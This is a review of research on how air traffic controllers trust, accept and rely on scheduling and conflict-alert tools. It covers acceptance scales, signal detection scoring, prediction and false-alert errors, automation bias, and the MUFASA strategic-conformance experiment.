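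Twelve controllers used the same scale in an experiment at Indianapolis with a tool that predicts conflicts. The ratings had a reliability of 0.78 for radar controllers and 0.81 for planning controllers, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. These figures apply to a group's average rating. If six people rated in each role, the reliability of one person's rating would be about 0.4. The scale is therefore better suited to comparing tools than to assessing one controller's attitude.

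CARS can detect effects that workload questionnaires miss. In Indianapolis, planning controllers found unstructured traffic more acceptable with the tool on, but their workload ratings showed no effect. Workload accounted for 36% of the variation in acceptance in the first study and 20% in the second. Lee, Kerns and Bone assume that controllers will use a tool more if they find it more acceptable. Neither study tested this assumption, the one that matters most to a manager deciding whether to buy the tool.

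### Brain scans

Questionnaires rely on what people can and will say about themselves. Pushparaj, Ayeni and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore looked for more direct evidence using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In *A Quantum-Inspired Model for Human-Automation Trust in Air Traffic Control* (2019), they showed people in a scanner five possible conflicts between aircraft, each followed by an advisory to accept or reject. They analysed the scans of two former controllers and two students. They argue that trust and distrust are partly independent, and borrow the idea of superposition from quantum physics to describe a mind holding both.

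*Evaluating Effective Connectivity of Trust in Human–Automation Interaction*, a brain study from outside air traffic, also suggests that trust and distrust are separate processes. In a later paper from Nanyang, *Comparing the emotional and cognitive components of initial trust formation*, Pushparaj, Alam and colleagues (2022) found that the emotional component showed more activity than the cognitive one when controllers first formed trust in a simulated conflict-detection aid.

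These results are a reason to doubt the single scale, but they are far from enough to replace it. The 2019 study tested only four people, and the brain regions it examined came from research on trust between humans. The study links some of those regions to uncertainty and risk, so activity there could mean that the person distrusted the advisory or found the conflict hard to judge. All five advisories were accurate, so the experiment could show whether people accepted good advice but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

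### Why the acceptance rate misleads

The simplest measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of advisories a person follows. Suppose controllers A and B receive the same 100 advisories, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Bad advisories accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
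| Acceptance rate | 82% | 58% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 74 |
| d′ | about 1.3 | about 1.8 |

A makes more correct decisions than B, but she accepts half of the bad advisories. She could still appear well calibrated because her acceptance rate is close to the tool's success rate of 80%. Someone who accepted all 100 advisories without looking would make 80 correct decisions, more than B.

Signal detection theory, a way of scoring decisions made under uncertainty, separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from their general readiness to say yes. The measure of ability is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

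d′ = z(share of good advisories accepted) − z(share of bad advisories accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52, 90% gives 1.28 and 10% gives −1.28. A's d′ is therefore 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and B's is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80. A person who accepted good and bad advisories equally often would have a d′ of zero.

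If A became strict enough to accept only 10% of the bad advisories, as B does, then with her present d′ she would accept only 50% of the good ones. B accepts 70%. (This assumes that people's impressions of good and bad advisories follow normal curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true.)

Whether A or B does better overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A refuses 8 good advisories and accepts 10 bad ones, while B refuses 24 good ones and accepts 2 bad ones. If refusing a good advisory does 1 unit of harm and accepting a bad one does k units, A's mistakes do 8 + 10k units of harm and B's do 24 + 2k. The totals are equal at k = 2, so B does better whenever accepting a bad advisory is more than twice as harmful as refusing a good one. That seems quite possible for a landing order, where refusing a good one may add a minute of delay but accepting a bad one may force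 the controller to rearrange several aircraft close to the runway.

A hundred advisories are too few to be sure that B is the better judge. If he had accepted four bad ones instead of two, his d′ would have been about 1.4, hardly above A's. Tools that work well produce few bad advisories, so researchers need long records to score the people who use them.

### Edits, response times and logs

Controllers often change an advisory instead of accepting or refusing it. In the Atlanta simulation, Hunt measured these edits as the difference between the speed the tool advised and the speed the controller gave the pilot. Small differences mean little because controllers tend to round speeds. In two of the six error conditions, Hunt found a link between the size of the edits and the delay shown for the aircraft. Hunt took this to mean that controllers were adjusting their reliance as the errors changed.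 Trust scores shifted in only one of those two conditions, and Hunt concluded that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

That conclusion agrees with Lee and See's theory, but the evidence for it is thin. The condition with large errors of both kinds had neither effect, which is hard to explain if the errors caused the effects. The analysis also covers only three controllers. The fourth stopped using the speed advisories after the second run because the tool was "jumping all over the place", and Hunt removed that controller's data. Hunt also excluded three cases in which the controller gave a speed that differed from the advised speed by more than 15%. The analysis therefore left out the clearest refusals in the experiment. A study of reliance should also count the times when a controller never asks for advice.

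Goillau and colleagues suggest that the speed of a controller's response could also indicate trust, but speed is hard to interpret alone. A controller may accept the tool's landing order quickly because they trust it or because they had already chosen the same order. Careful checking or a busy radio frequency may slow the response.

In a simulator, researchers can add known errors and give several people the same traffic, but no real aircraft can collide. One controller told Goillau and colleagues that trust results would probably differ in real operations, and Goillau's team thinks people may accept tools in a simulator that they would not rely on at work. Moray disagreed, having found that British military controllers worked the same way in simulators and in real operations.

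Operational logs cover real traffic over months or years. An override log, which lists the advisories that people changed or rejected, can show that refusals cluster in certain weather or on certain watches, but not why, unless people also record their reasons. In EUROCONTROL's December trial, some controllers ignored a conflict tool because they did not trust it and others because they did not find it useful, and both would look the same in a log. Compliance under a metering rule is even weaker evidence of what people think of the tool. Outsiders can seldom get such logs, and no override data are public for SMART, a system the FAA is putting into service.

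### Who decides which advisories were good

To calculate d′, an analyst has to sort the advisories into good and bad. This is fairly easy for a predicted conflict, because the analyst can work out how close the two aircraft would have come. Hunt notes that some advisories are neither simply correct nor incorrect, because the predictions behind them lose accuracy gradually. People also want different things from a schedule. An advisory to land H2 before M1 is good for a planner who wants less delay but bad for a controller who has no room to do it.

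Suppose a panel of controllers reviews the 100 advisories and decides that ten of the 80 "good" ones would have created too much work, leaving 70 good and 30 bad. Suppose also that A accepted all ten and B refused them. The same decisions now give A 72 correct and B 84, which reverses their order. Their d′ values become about 0.8 for A and 2.3 for B.

Scoring only the advisories that all the judges agree on would avoid the dispute, but researchers would then learn little about the contested ones, where a controller's own judgement probably matters most.

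## What prediction errors and false alerts do to reliance

Every scheduling tool depends on predictions, so an advisory can be good when it appears and bad ten minutes later because the wind differed from the forecast. Frequent prediction errors can lead people to stop using a tool (disuse), and long periods without errors can lead them to rely on it too much (misuse). Much of the research on both problems used tools that warn of conflicts between aircraft, so some of it applies only partly to scheduling.

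### How an error gets into the schedule

Suppose a jet flies the last 200 nautical miles to a metering point at an airspeed of 450 knots with a 70-knot tailwind. It covers the ground at 520 knots and takes 1,385 seconds. If the forecast tailwind is 80 knots, the tool's estimate is about 26 seconds too early. If the forecast is 100 knots, the estimate is about 75 seconds too early. (These sums ignore the descent, when the aircraft slows down.)

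The controller sees this error as a wrong amount of delay. Morey, Prevôt and colleagues explain in *Controller Strategies for Automation Tool Use under Varying Levels of Trajectory Prediction* that a forecast that exaggerates the tailwind makes an aircraft seem likely to arrive earlier than it will, so the display shows more delay than the aircraft needs to absorb. A controller who slows it by the full amount will make it late. If she does nothing, the displayed delay shrinks because the aircraft has less distance left to fly in the misforecast wind. With 100 miles to go, the 30-knot error amounts to only about 38 seconds.

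Aircraft also differ from the tool's model of them. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, by Mercer, Bienert and colleagues, gives the example of a jet at 35,000 feet that would normally need 100 nautical miles to descend to 12,000 feet with its engines idling. If this jet needs 110, it starts down ten miles earlier than the tool predicts. The tool then gets the jet's altitude wrong as well as its time, so it may also misjudge which other aircraft the jet will pass close to.

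Pilots and controllers also add errors. In Mercer and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft descending at idle could drift up to 10 knots from its target speed before its flight computer corrected it. If a controller tells a pilot to slow to 240 knots but doesn't type the new speed into the tool, the tool keeps using the old speed and corrects its predictions only gradually, as new radar positions arrive. The predictions therefore get worse when a controller is too busy to type, which is also when she most needs them to be accurate.

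### Why the landing order changes

In the four-aircraft example, the tool predicts that M1 could land at 30 seconds and H2 at 60. Suppose each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The error in the gap between them then has a standard deviation of

√(30² + 30²) ≈ 42 seconds

The predicted order is wrong if the gap is off by more than 30 seconds (0.71 standard deviations) in the unfavourable direction, which has a probability of about 24%.

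The errors are often correlated, though. Two aircraft on the same route fly through the same wind, so a bad forecast shifts both estimates the same way and much of the error cancels out. A correlation of 0.8 lowers the chance of a reversal to about 6%. When aircraft come from opposite directions, a wind that speeds up one slows the other, and a correlation of −0.8 raises the chance to about 30%. The order is therefore least certain where streams from different directions merge, which is also where controllers most need a plan.

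A tiny change in estimated arrival times can have a large effect on the schedule. Suppose a tool orders aircraft first come, first served and recalculates with every radar update. If aircraft M1 is ahead of aircraft H2, and H2's estimated arrival becomes one second earlier than M1's, the tool swaps them.

| Aircraft | Lands at, with M1 ahead of H2 | Lands at, with H2 ahead of M1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
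| H1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| M1 | 150 | 225 | 75 seconds later |
| H2 | 225 | 75 | 150 seconds earlier |
| M2 | 375 | 300 | 75 seconds earlier |

The new schedule has less total delay, but a controller who has already started slowing H2 to lose 165 seconds cannot get back the time H2 has lost. To follow the new order, she must speed H2 up, slow M1 down, explain both changes to the pilots, and possibly call the next sector, which was expecting M1 first. If a later update puts M1 back in front, she must undo all of this. After one or two reversals, it is reasonable to wait until the order settles, but waiting uses up the time when a small speed change would have been enough.

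A freeze horizon prevents these reversals, so controllers can act early and neighbouring sectors can work to the same plan. But the tool can no longer use the better estimates that arrive later. The next table shows this trade-off for M1 and H2. It assumes, for illustration, that the error in each prediction falls from 30 seconds to 10 as the aircraft get closer.

| Flying time left at the freeze | Error in each prediction | Chance that M1 and H2 are in the wrong order | Delay that a 10% lower speed can absorb |
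|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 24% | 200 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 20 seconds | 14% | 133 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 2% | 67 seconds |

With M1 in front, H2 has to lose 165 seconds. Only the earliest freeze leaves enough time to do that with a 10% speed reduction. After a later freeze, the controller has to slow H2 more sharply or also send it on a longer path. The controller then has to give more instructions and keep H2 clear of more aircraft.

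A wrong order may do little harm in heavy traffic. M1 and H2 each have at least two minutes of delay to absorb, so both can still meet their scheduled times if the estimates were off by 30 seconds, although H2 waits behind an aircraft it could have preceded. An error in H1's estimate matters more because H1 has no delay to absorb. If an unexpected headwind makes it 30 seconds late, the minimum gaps delay all three aircraft behind it by 30 seconds each, adding two minutes to the total delay.

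After the schedule is frozen, an aircraft's scheduled time stays fixed, but its estimated time keeps changing, and so does the delay shown on the controller's display. In NASA's Atlanta simulation, the freeze horizon was 200 nautical miles from the metering point, farther out than either test sector extended. The controllers therefore had fixed targets throughout, but unreliable information about how far each aircraft was from meeting its target.

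### How controllers met the schedule with a bad forecast

The simulation that supplied Hunt's trust scores also tested how large the errors could get before the tools became useless. Four retired controllers worked in two teams, which handled the same traffic separately. Each team had a high sector feeding a low one. Over twelve main runs, the wind forecast was wrong by 0, 10, 20 or 30 knots, and the typical error in how far an aircraft needed to climb or descend was 0, 5% or 12.5%.

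The controllers delivered 578 of 598 aircraft (97%) within 25 seconds of the scheduled time. No combination of errors brought the on-time rate below 94%, and average workload stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 on a six-point scale. In two further runs with a 40-knot wind error, every aircraft was on time. A 30-knot error can shift an estimate by about 75 seconds, three times the margin, so the controllers must have been correcting for such errors.

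Morey and colleagues compared the two controllers in the high sector to work out how they compensated for the error. The controllers learned its size by watching the first arrivals, and one said that two aircraft were enough. Then, instead of bringing the displayed delay to zero, a controller might hand an aircraft to the low sector with 30 to 50 seconds still showing, or 10 to 20 seconds past zero. The pairs often agreed on one figure for the west route and another for the northwest, since the wind affected each route differently.

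Both controllers asked the tool for speeds but often gave the pilot something slightly different. One also used its route planner in a way the designers probably didn't intend. He entered a longer route to see how it changed the delay, then gave the pilot a heading instead, so he could turn the aircraft back once it had lost enough time. He issued 1,386 instructions, and the other controller issued 1,055. His team's workload averaged 2.7, compared with 1.9 for the other team, and its punctuality was slightly worse.

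The tool helped by recalculating an aircraft's delay as soon as a controller entered an instruction. In two later runs, controllers used tools like those of the time, which lacked this feature, and 87% of aircraft were on time while workload rose to 3.3. When the researchers restored only the immediate recalculation for speed changes, the results were about as good as with the full set of tools. This suggests that quick feedback may help more than a better recommendation, although there were only two runs with each set of tools.

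The experiment made the errors fairly easy to learn. The researchers described the source and size of the errors before each run, raised them gradually over the main runs, and kept the wind error constant for all 55 minutes. Aircraft were usually two minutes apart, so a small timing error did not bring them too close together. Mercer and colleagues accept that learning would probably be disrupted if the errors changed more often. However, the aircraft performance errors varied between aircraft, and the controllers managed those too, presumably by adjusting each aircraft as its estimate settled.

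Prediction errors may also have made it harder to keep aircraft separated, which the punctuality figures do not measure. Aircraft lost their required separation five times in the 23 runs, always with large errors in both wind and aircraft performance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers who were busy correcting the tool paid less attention to nearby aircraft. The traffic is another possible explanation, since three of the five losses came in the hardest traffic scenario and the other two involved the same controller and the same pair of aircraft, replayed with different call signs. None occurred in the two runs with the 40-knot error.

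Even so, the simulation shows that people can make good use of a tool without believing what it displays. They knew how far off the delay figure was and allowed for it. Mercer and colleagues hope further data will confirm that automation "does not have to be perfect, just predictable", which fits what British controllers said about knowing their tools' weak spots. On-time arrivals are poor evidence that controllers rely on a tool, because aircraft arrived on time even with the controller who had given up on the speed advisories.

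### Why most alerts can be false

An alert gives controllers no number to adjust, so they cannot compensate for a false one. They can learn only how often alerts are wrong, and alerts for rare events are likely to be wrong often, even when the tool is good.

Suppose a conflict tool examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 200, or 2%, would come too close. The tool detects 95% of these conflicts, so it gives 190 correct alerts. It also gives false alerts for 5% of the 9,800 harmless pairs, or 490. Only 190 of the 680 alerts, or 28%, are therefore correct. An engineer can accurately report that the tool is right about 95% of all pairs, even though most of the alerts a controller sees are false.

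Even if the tool caught every conflict, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 29%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% would raise that share to 44% if detection stayed at its current level, but the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the tool less sensitive, which also makes it miss more conflicts. If detection fell to 85% as a result, 41% of alerts would be real and the tool would miss 30 conflicts instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those 30 the controller would notice anyway.

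The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common real conflicts are. If only 0.2% of aircraft pairs were in real conflict, the same tool would be right in fewer than 4% of its alerts. Controllers who separate aircraft early make real conflicts rarer, so good controllers may get a higher proportion of false alerts than poor controllers using the same software.

Field studies have found very different rates of false and nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres and 44% of those near airports were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 alerts from an eleven-month period in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false. These figures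 are not strictly comparable, because Friedman-Berg and colleagues based theirs on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. An alert could therefore count as a nuisance because the controller was already dealing with the problem.

The same arithmetic applies to a flow tool that warns of overloaded sectors, if overloads are rare. It does not apply directly to predicted landing times, because every arriving aircraft gets one and the controller wants to know how far off the prediction is, rather than whether an alert is true or false.

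### Whether controllers ignore alerts after false ones

After many false alerts, people may respond slowly or not at all to a real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in radar records from five American facilities. The study used aircraft tracks around 497 conflict alerts to check whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or altitude in response and how quickly, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

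Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert began. They were mostly finding conflicts themselves, so they needed the alerts less, and distrusting them was less likely to cause harm.

This is good evidence that frequent false alerts do not make controllers stop separating aircraft, but weaker evidence that they do not harm trust. With only five facilities to compare, a modest effect would be hard to detect. A controller who ignores every alert but watches the radar carefully would also look the same in these records as one who takes every alert seriously.

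A missing response to an alert also proves little. An FAA study of field data, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many alerts were very brief. In a laboratory experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, student pilots did comply less with a cockpit traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms. They were also flying a simulated aircraft, and they controlled it better as they complied less. Unlike controllers, they were not giving traffic their full attention, so the alert probably mattered more to them.

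The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025 shows how much a count of controllers' responses to alerts can miss. An Army helicopter struck an airliner that was approaching to land, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. According to the NTSB (2026), the U.S. accident investigation board, the tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it.

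The controller had therefore not ignored the problem, and he later recalled noticing it during his own scan. But he did not issue a safety alert, which would have told the pilots where the other aircraft was and what to do immediately. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports the board's conclusion that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together, with up to twelve aircraft on frequency. He also expected the helicopter crew to stay clear by sight, as they had said they would and as crews there regularly did.

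Earlier alerts may have made this one seem less urgent. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that conflict alerts were common at the airport and that desensitisation was a concern. The display also showed severe and mild conflicts in the same way. The investigation cannot separate any effect of earlier alerts from the effects of workload and the controller's expectations. If false alerts did have an effect, it was on how strongly he responded. A study that records only whether and when controllers respond would not detect that effect.

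### Following a tool without checking it

A tool that is nearly always right can leave controllers less able to catch the conflicts it misses. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulation of free flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed to report a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

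An aid can make a controller worse at noticing the conflicts it misses and still be worth having. In an invented example, a controller working alone detects 90% of conflicts. With an aid, she detects 99% of the conflicts it reports but only 60% of those it misses. If the aid reports 95% of conflicts, she detects 97% overall. She does better with the aid than without it as long as it reports more than about 77%. An average over all conflicts would show this benefit, but it would not show that she has become worse at detecting the conflicts the aid misses, where nothing else will help her.

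Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*…, also found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid, and that their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. Missed conflicts seemed to do marginally more harm than false alarms. With the imperfect aid, controllers felt more confident of managing without automation. By Lee and Moray's rule, they should then have relied on it less, but if they did, it did not protect their performance.

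*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on this kind of failure and distinguishes two forms. Complacency, or failing to monitor an automated task closely enough, appears when people are also doing manual tasks that compete for their attention. Automation bias is relying on a tool's advice instead of properly examining the evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the tool did not prompt them, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

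Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Reminding everyone to check the tool after an incident is therefore unlikely to help much. Since the cause is competition for attention, reducing people's other tasks at busy times seems more promising.

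An arrival sequencer could make either error. If a pilot reports a problem that will delay H2 and nobody enters it, the timeline does not change, and a sequencer who waits for it to change commits an error of omission. If she puts H2 ahead of M1 as advised while the radar shows H2 falling behind, she commits an error of commission. The explanation based on attention is not specific to conflict detection, so it probably holds for scheduling too.

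Controllers may miss errors less often with a scheduling tool than with a conflict alert tool. A controller can leave a conflict tool alone until it sounds, but she has to act on a landing order for every aircraft, and in doing so she watches the traffic that would reveal a mistake. She will probably notice a schedule that brings aircraft too close together, but is less likely to notice one that is safe and wasteful. If somebody has set the landing rate too low, the spacing looks comfortable, every aircraft meets its time, and the unnecessary delay can continue for hours.

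*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* tested an aid that is closer to a scheduling tool, because it recommended how to resolve conflicts as well as detecting them. The 24 participants did better with the aid than without it, even when it was sometimes wrong. They trusted it less when it was unreliable but depended on it just as much. The result is milder than Metzger and Parasuraman's, perhaps because a person can examine a bad recommendation on the screen, but an aid that misses a conflict displays nothing to examine.

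People sometimes follow an aid's wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicts it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people supervising a simulated process with aids that automated different amounts of the work. Some who followed wrong advice had not checked all the relevant information. Others had seen the contradictory information and discounted it, or had looked at it without taking it in. A record of a controller opening the right window before accepting an advisory is therefore weak evidence that she checked the advisory.

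### Taking over, and losing the skill to do so

Manzey and colleagues also found that, although complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation, people who had used the most highly automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to working by hand. Sethumadhavan found a similar pattern in air traffic, General Aviation News (2009) reported. She trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were less able to detect collisions.

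These results do not show skill loss. The participants had only just learned the tasks, and someone who has not been following the traffic will struggle to take over however skilled she is. Skill loss means that a controller can no longer do the job well even with a full picture of the traffic, because she has not done it for months or years. To measure it, researchers would need to test how well controllers sequence aircraft by hand at intervals after an arrival manager is introduced, and preferably compare them with controllers at a facility without one. EUROCONTROL's *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (2004) offers a framework for predicting how automation will change the skills that controllers need, but predictions cannot replace these measurements.

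This possibility affects how to interpret the Atlanta results. Those controllers averaged almost 24 years of experience and had retired by 2008, so they had learned to space arrivals without the prototype tools in the simulation. When the tool recommended a speed, they could tell roughly what effect that speed would have and choose a better one. A controller who has used such a tool since her first day of training may be just as quick to see that its estimates are off by 40 seconds, but be much less sure what speed to give the pilot instead.

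## When the tool's plan differs from the controller's own

Even with perfect predictions, a scheduling tool can recommend a plan that a controller would not have chosen. The tool ranks schedules by its objective, and controllers usually care about several things that a simple objective leaves out. Controllers also have habits, so they may reject a plan because it is worse than its score suggests or only because it is unfamiliar.

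### What total delay leaves out

The delay totals in the four-aircraft example leave out the work of getting one aircraft past another. Suppose the designers add a penalty of c seconds for each overtaking.

| Landing order | Total delay | Overtakings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, M1, H2, M2 | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| H1, H2, M1, M2 | 420 | 1 | 420 + c |
| M1, M2, H1, H2 | 390 | 3 | 390 + 3c |

If c is below 15 seconds, the tool should choose the last order. Between 15 and 150 seconds, it should put H2 ahead of M1, and above 150 it should leave the aircraft in order of arrival. A controller who refuses the swap because of the work it involves is therefore treating one overtaking as worse than 150 seconds of delay. That seems excessive if the aircraft come from different directions and H2 only has to reach the merge first. It may be reasonable if they are 30 seconds apart on the same route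 and the radio is busy.

No single value of c will suit every case. *Human performance and strategies while solving an aircraft routing and sequencing problem* (Argyle, Houghton and colleagues, 2018) describes runway controllers at Heathrow frequently having one aircraft overtake another on taxiways and in holding areas to keep a good take-off order. Individual controllers also prefer certain routes across the airfield, so the same swap may be easy for one controller and awkward for another. A swap in the air can also make work for the previous sector, where another controller has to start speeding up H2 and slowing M1.

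Total delay also doesn't show how the delay is divided between airlines. Suppose one airline operates both heavy aircraft and another operates both medium ones. In order of arrival, the heavies have 165 seconds of delay between them and the mediums 405. Putting H2 ahead of M1 reduces the heavies' delay to 15 seconds and leaves the mediums' at 405, so only one airline benefits. The order with the lowest total delay gives the mediums 15 seconds and the heavies 375. *Analysis of sequencing and scheduling methods for arrival traffic* describes first come, first served as a fair order, and *Rule Derivation for Arrival Aircraft Sequencing* notes that people consider it fair to all airlines. A controller who keeps to it also has less to explain when a pilot asks why another aircraft went first.

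### Room for surprises

When a tool minimises total delay, any unused time on the runway counts as waste, but a controller may leave some so that a late aircraft disrupts fewer others. Suppose she follows the order H1, H2, M1, M2 and adds 15 seconds to each gap. Total delay rises from 420 to 510 seconds. If H1 is then 30 seconds late, total delay becomes 540 seconds in the tight schedule and 555 in the looser one. The looser schedule has more delay in both cases, but M1 and M2 keep their landing times, whereas all four times change in the tight schedule. The controller therefore has two fewer aircraft to deal with, a benefit that total delay does not measure.

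Even novices tend to keep some space free when they plan. Argyle and colleagues had thirty people with no air traffic experience play a board game in which they moved 27 aircraft through a Heathrow holding area to the runway. Most kept one path fairly clear for late arrivals. On one of the two boards, several of the players who found the best solution kept the last space before the runway empty until they had decided which aircraft would go next. But players found the best solution in only 8 of 59 games, which shows why people could use a tool's help. In seven of those eight, they had been given the take-off order and only had to carry it out.

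Project 16.05.02 of SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, examined the conflict between precise plans and flexibility. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011) discusses tools that lock traffic into a certain state on or before the day of the flights, making it harder for controllers and pilots to rearrange traffic when the plan fails. An arrival manager that schedules to the second and freezes the order early would be an example. The researchers modelled who does what in planning, wrote scenarios with abnormal events, and discussed them with controllers and pilots at two workshops.

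The workshops led to a list of eight situations in which automated planning might reduce flexibility, and then to a checklist of five points for designers. They should:

- find out who plans in each setting and how much time people have to intervene;
- include the frequent actions that people take outside formal procedures;
- consider how abnormal events affect places with different time limits;
- let people see the reasons for the tool's output;
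- make the plan flexible enough to absorb last-minute changes without long delays.

Informal actions are easy to neglect. If two sectors regularly agree by phone to exchange a pair of aircraft, a tool built from the written procedures may leave no time for the call. The project collected expert opinion about what could go wrong but did not measure how often it does. It also left the solutions to the teams building the tools, so the checklist is more useful for identifying the problem than for deciding how much spare room a schedule needs.

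### Preferences that are hard to put into numbers

A designer can at least try to quantify overtaking or spare time, but what makes a plan look normal to controllers is harder to quantify. According to Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, and these expectations remain extremely difficult to capture in a cost function. Optimisation often produces flight paths that meet every mathematical requirement but look erratic. Kent and colleagues argue that this reduces trust and makes the manoeuvre harder to express in standard radio phrases.

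Agent Mallard resolves conflicts by choosing from a ranked library of strategies that controllers already use, and it tests each one in Project Bluebird's simulation of the airspace before acting on it. Early walkthroughs with British controllers suggest that its behaviour matches expert reasoning, but so far it has worked only in simplified scenarios.

NASA built controllers' preferences into a tool much earlier. Davis et al. (1997) describe how the Final Approach Spacing Tool assigned runways at Dallas/Fort Worth using rules that accounted for workload as well as performance. They based the rules on more than 2,000 hours of simulations with controllers. Isaacson et al. (1997) describe a similar approach to the landing order. In the field tests, controllers could reject the runway assignments but mostly followed them, and capacity increased. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell how much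 the workload rules contributed because only one version was tested.

### Strategic conformance

Another approach is to make the tool's solutions resemble those of the person using it. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title phrase to mean how closely a tool's solution and apparent reasoning match the person's own. A controller has to infer the reasoning because she sees only the result. If the tool lands H2 before M1, as she would have done, she may assume that it used the same criteria, even if it chose that order only to save fuel.

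Most of Westin's work concerns conflicts, which often have several safe solutions. Suppose two aircraft at the same speed are about to cross at right angles. A controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Many controllers turn one behind the other because that leaves them little to monitor, while some prefer to split the detour between the two. A computer that minimises distance or fuel may produce a different solution from either group's.

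EUROCONTROL had already tried to build a tool around controllers' strategies. Its Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) offered a ranked list of solutions from a library intended to suit most controllers. Westin reports that in small tests, controllers liked the tool overall but spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred, and sometimes doubted that the suggested one would work. Preferences also varied by location, with controllers in Lisbon tending to turn aircraft and those in Malmö tending to change their altitude. A library built for the average controller may therefore suit few controllers well.

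### The MUFASA experiment

MUFASA, a SESAR project on which Westin worked with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, tested what would happen if a tool solved problems exactly as each controller did. No such tool existed, so the researchers first recorded sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, handling short traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints so that controllers could meet the same conflict several times without recognising it.

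About two weeks later, the same controllers worked the scenarios again with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advisories were based on their own earlier solutions, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and then rated how far they agreed with it. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

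| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers had told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, so doubts about safety should have played little part. Controllers responded faster to their own solutions partly because they accepted more of them, and accepting took less time than rejecting. The average times for each combination suggest that this accounts for about a third of the difference in response time.

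Controllers nevertheless rejected 64 of the 256 advisories based on their own solutions, or 25%. They rejected 43% of those based on their colleagues' solutions. If they would have rejected 25% of any sound advice, the mismatch with their own solutions explains only about 18 of those 43 percentage points. A manager who saw only the 43% might blame all of it on the tool's unfamiliar way of working.

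Heavier traffic raised acceptance about as much as a matching solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the complex scenarios and 57.0% in the simple ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate in busy traffic may therefore mean that controllers checked the plans less, not that the plans were better.

The experiment differed from real work in several ways. Scenarios ran at four times normal speed, aircraft could not change altitude, and there was no wind. The controllers had an average of 2.5 years' experience. The advisories resolved a conflict between two aircraft, whereas a landing order affects every aircraft in the stream. The result is good evidence that resemblance can affect acceptance, but weak evidence of how much it would matter for an arrival manager.

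### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested whether controllers had simply been inconsistent. They gave fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same conflict four times in disguised form. How consistent the controllers were depended on how detailed the measure was. Seven always turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, four always turned one to pass in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent on this measure, but they disagreed about which solution was better. Only three of the fourteen turned the same aircraft to the right every time.

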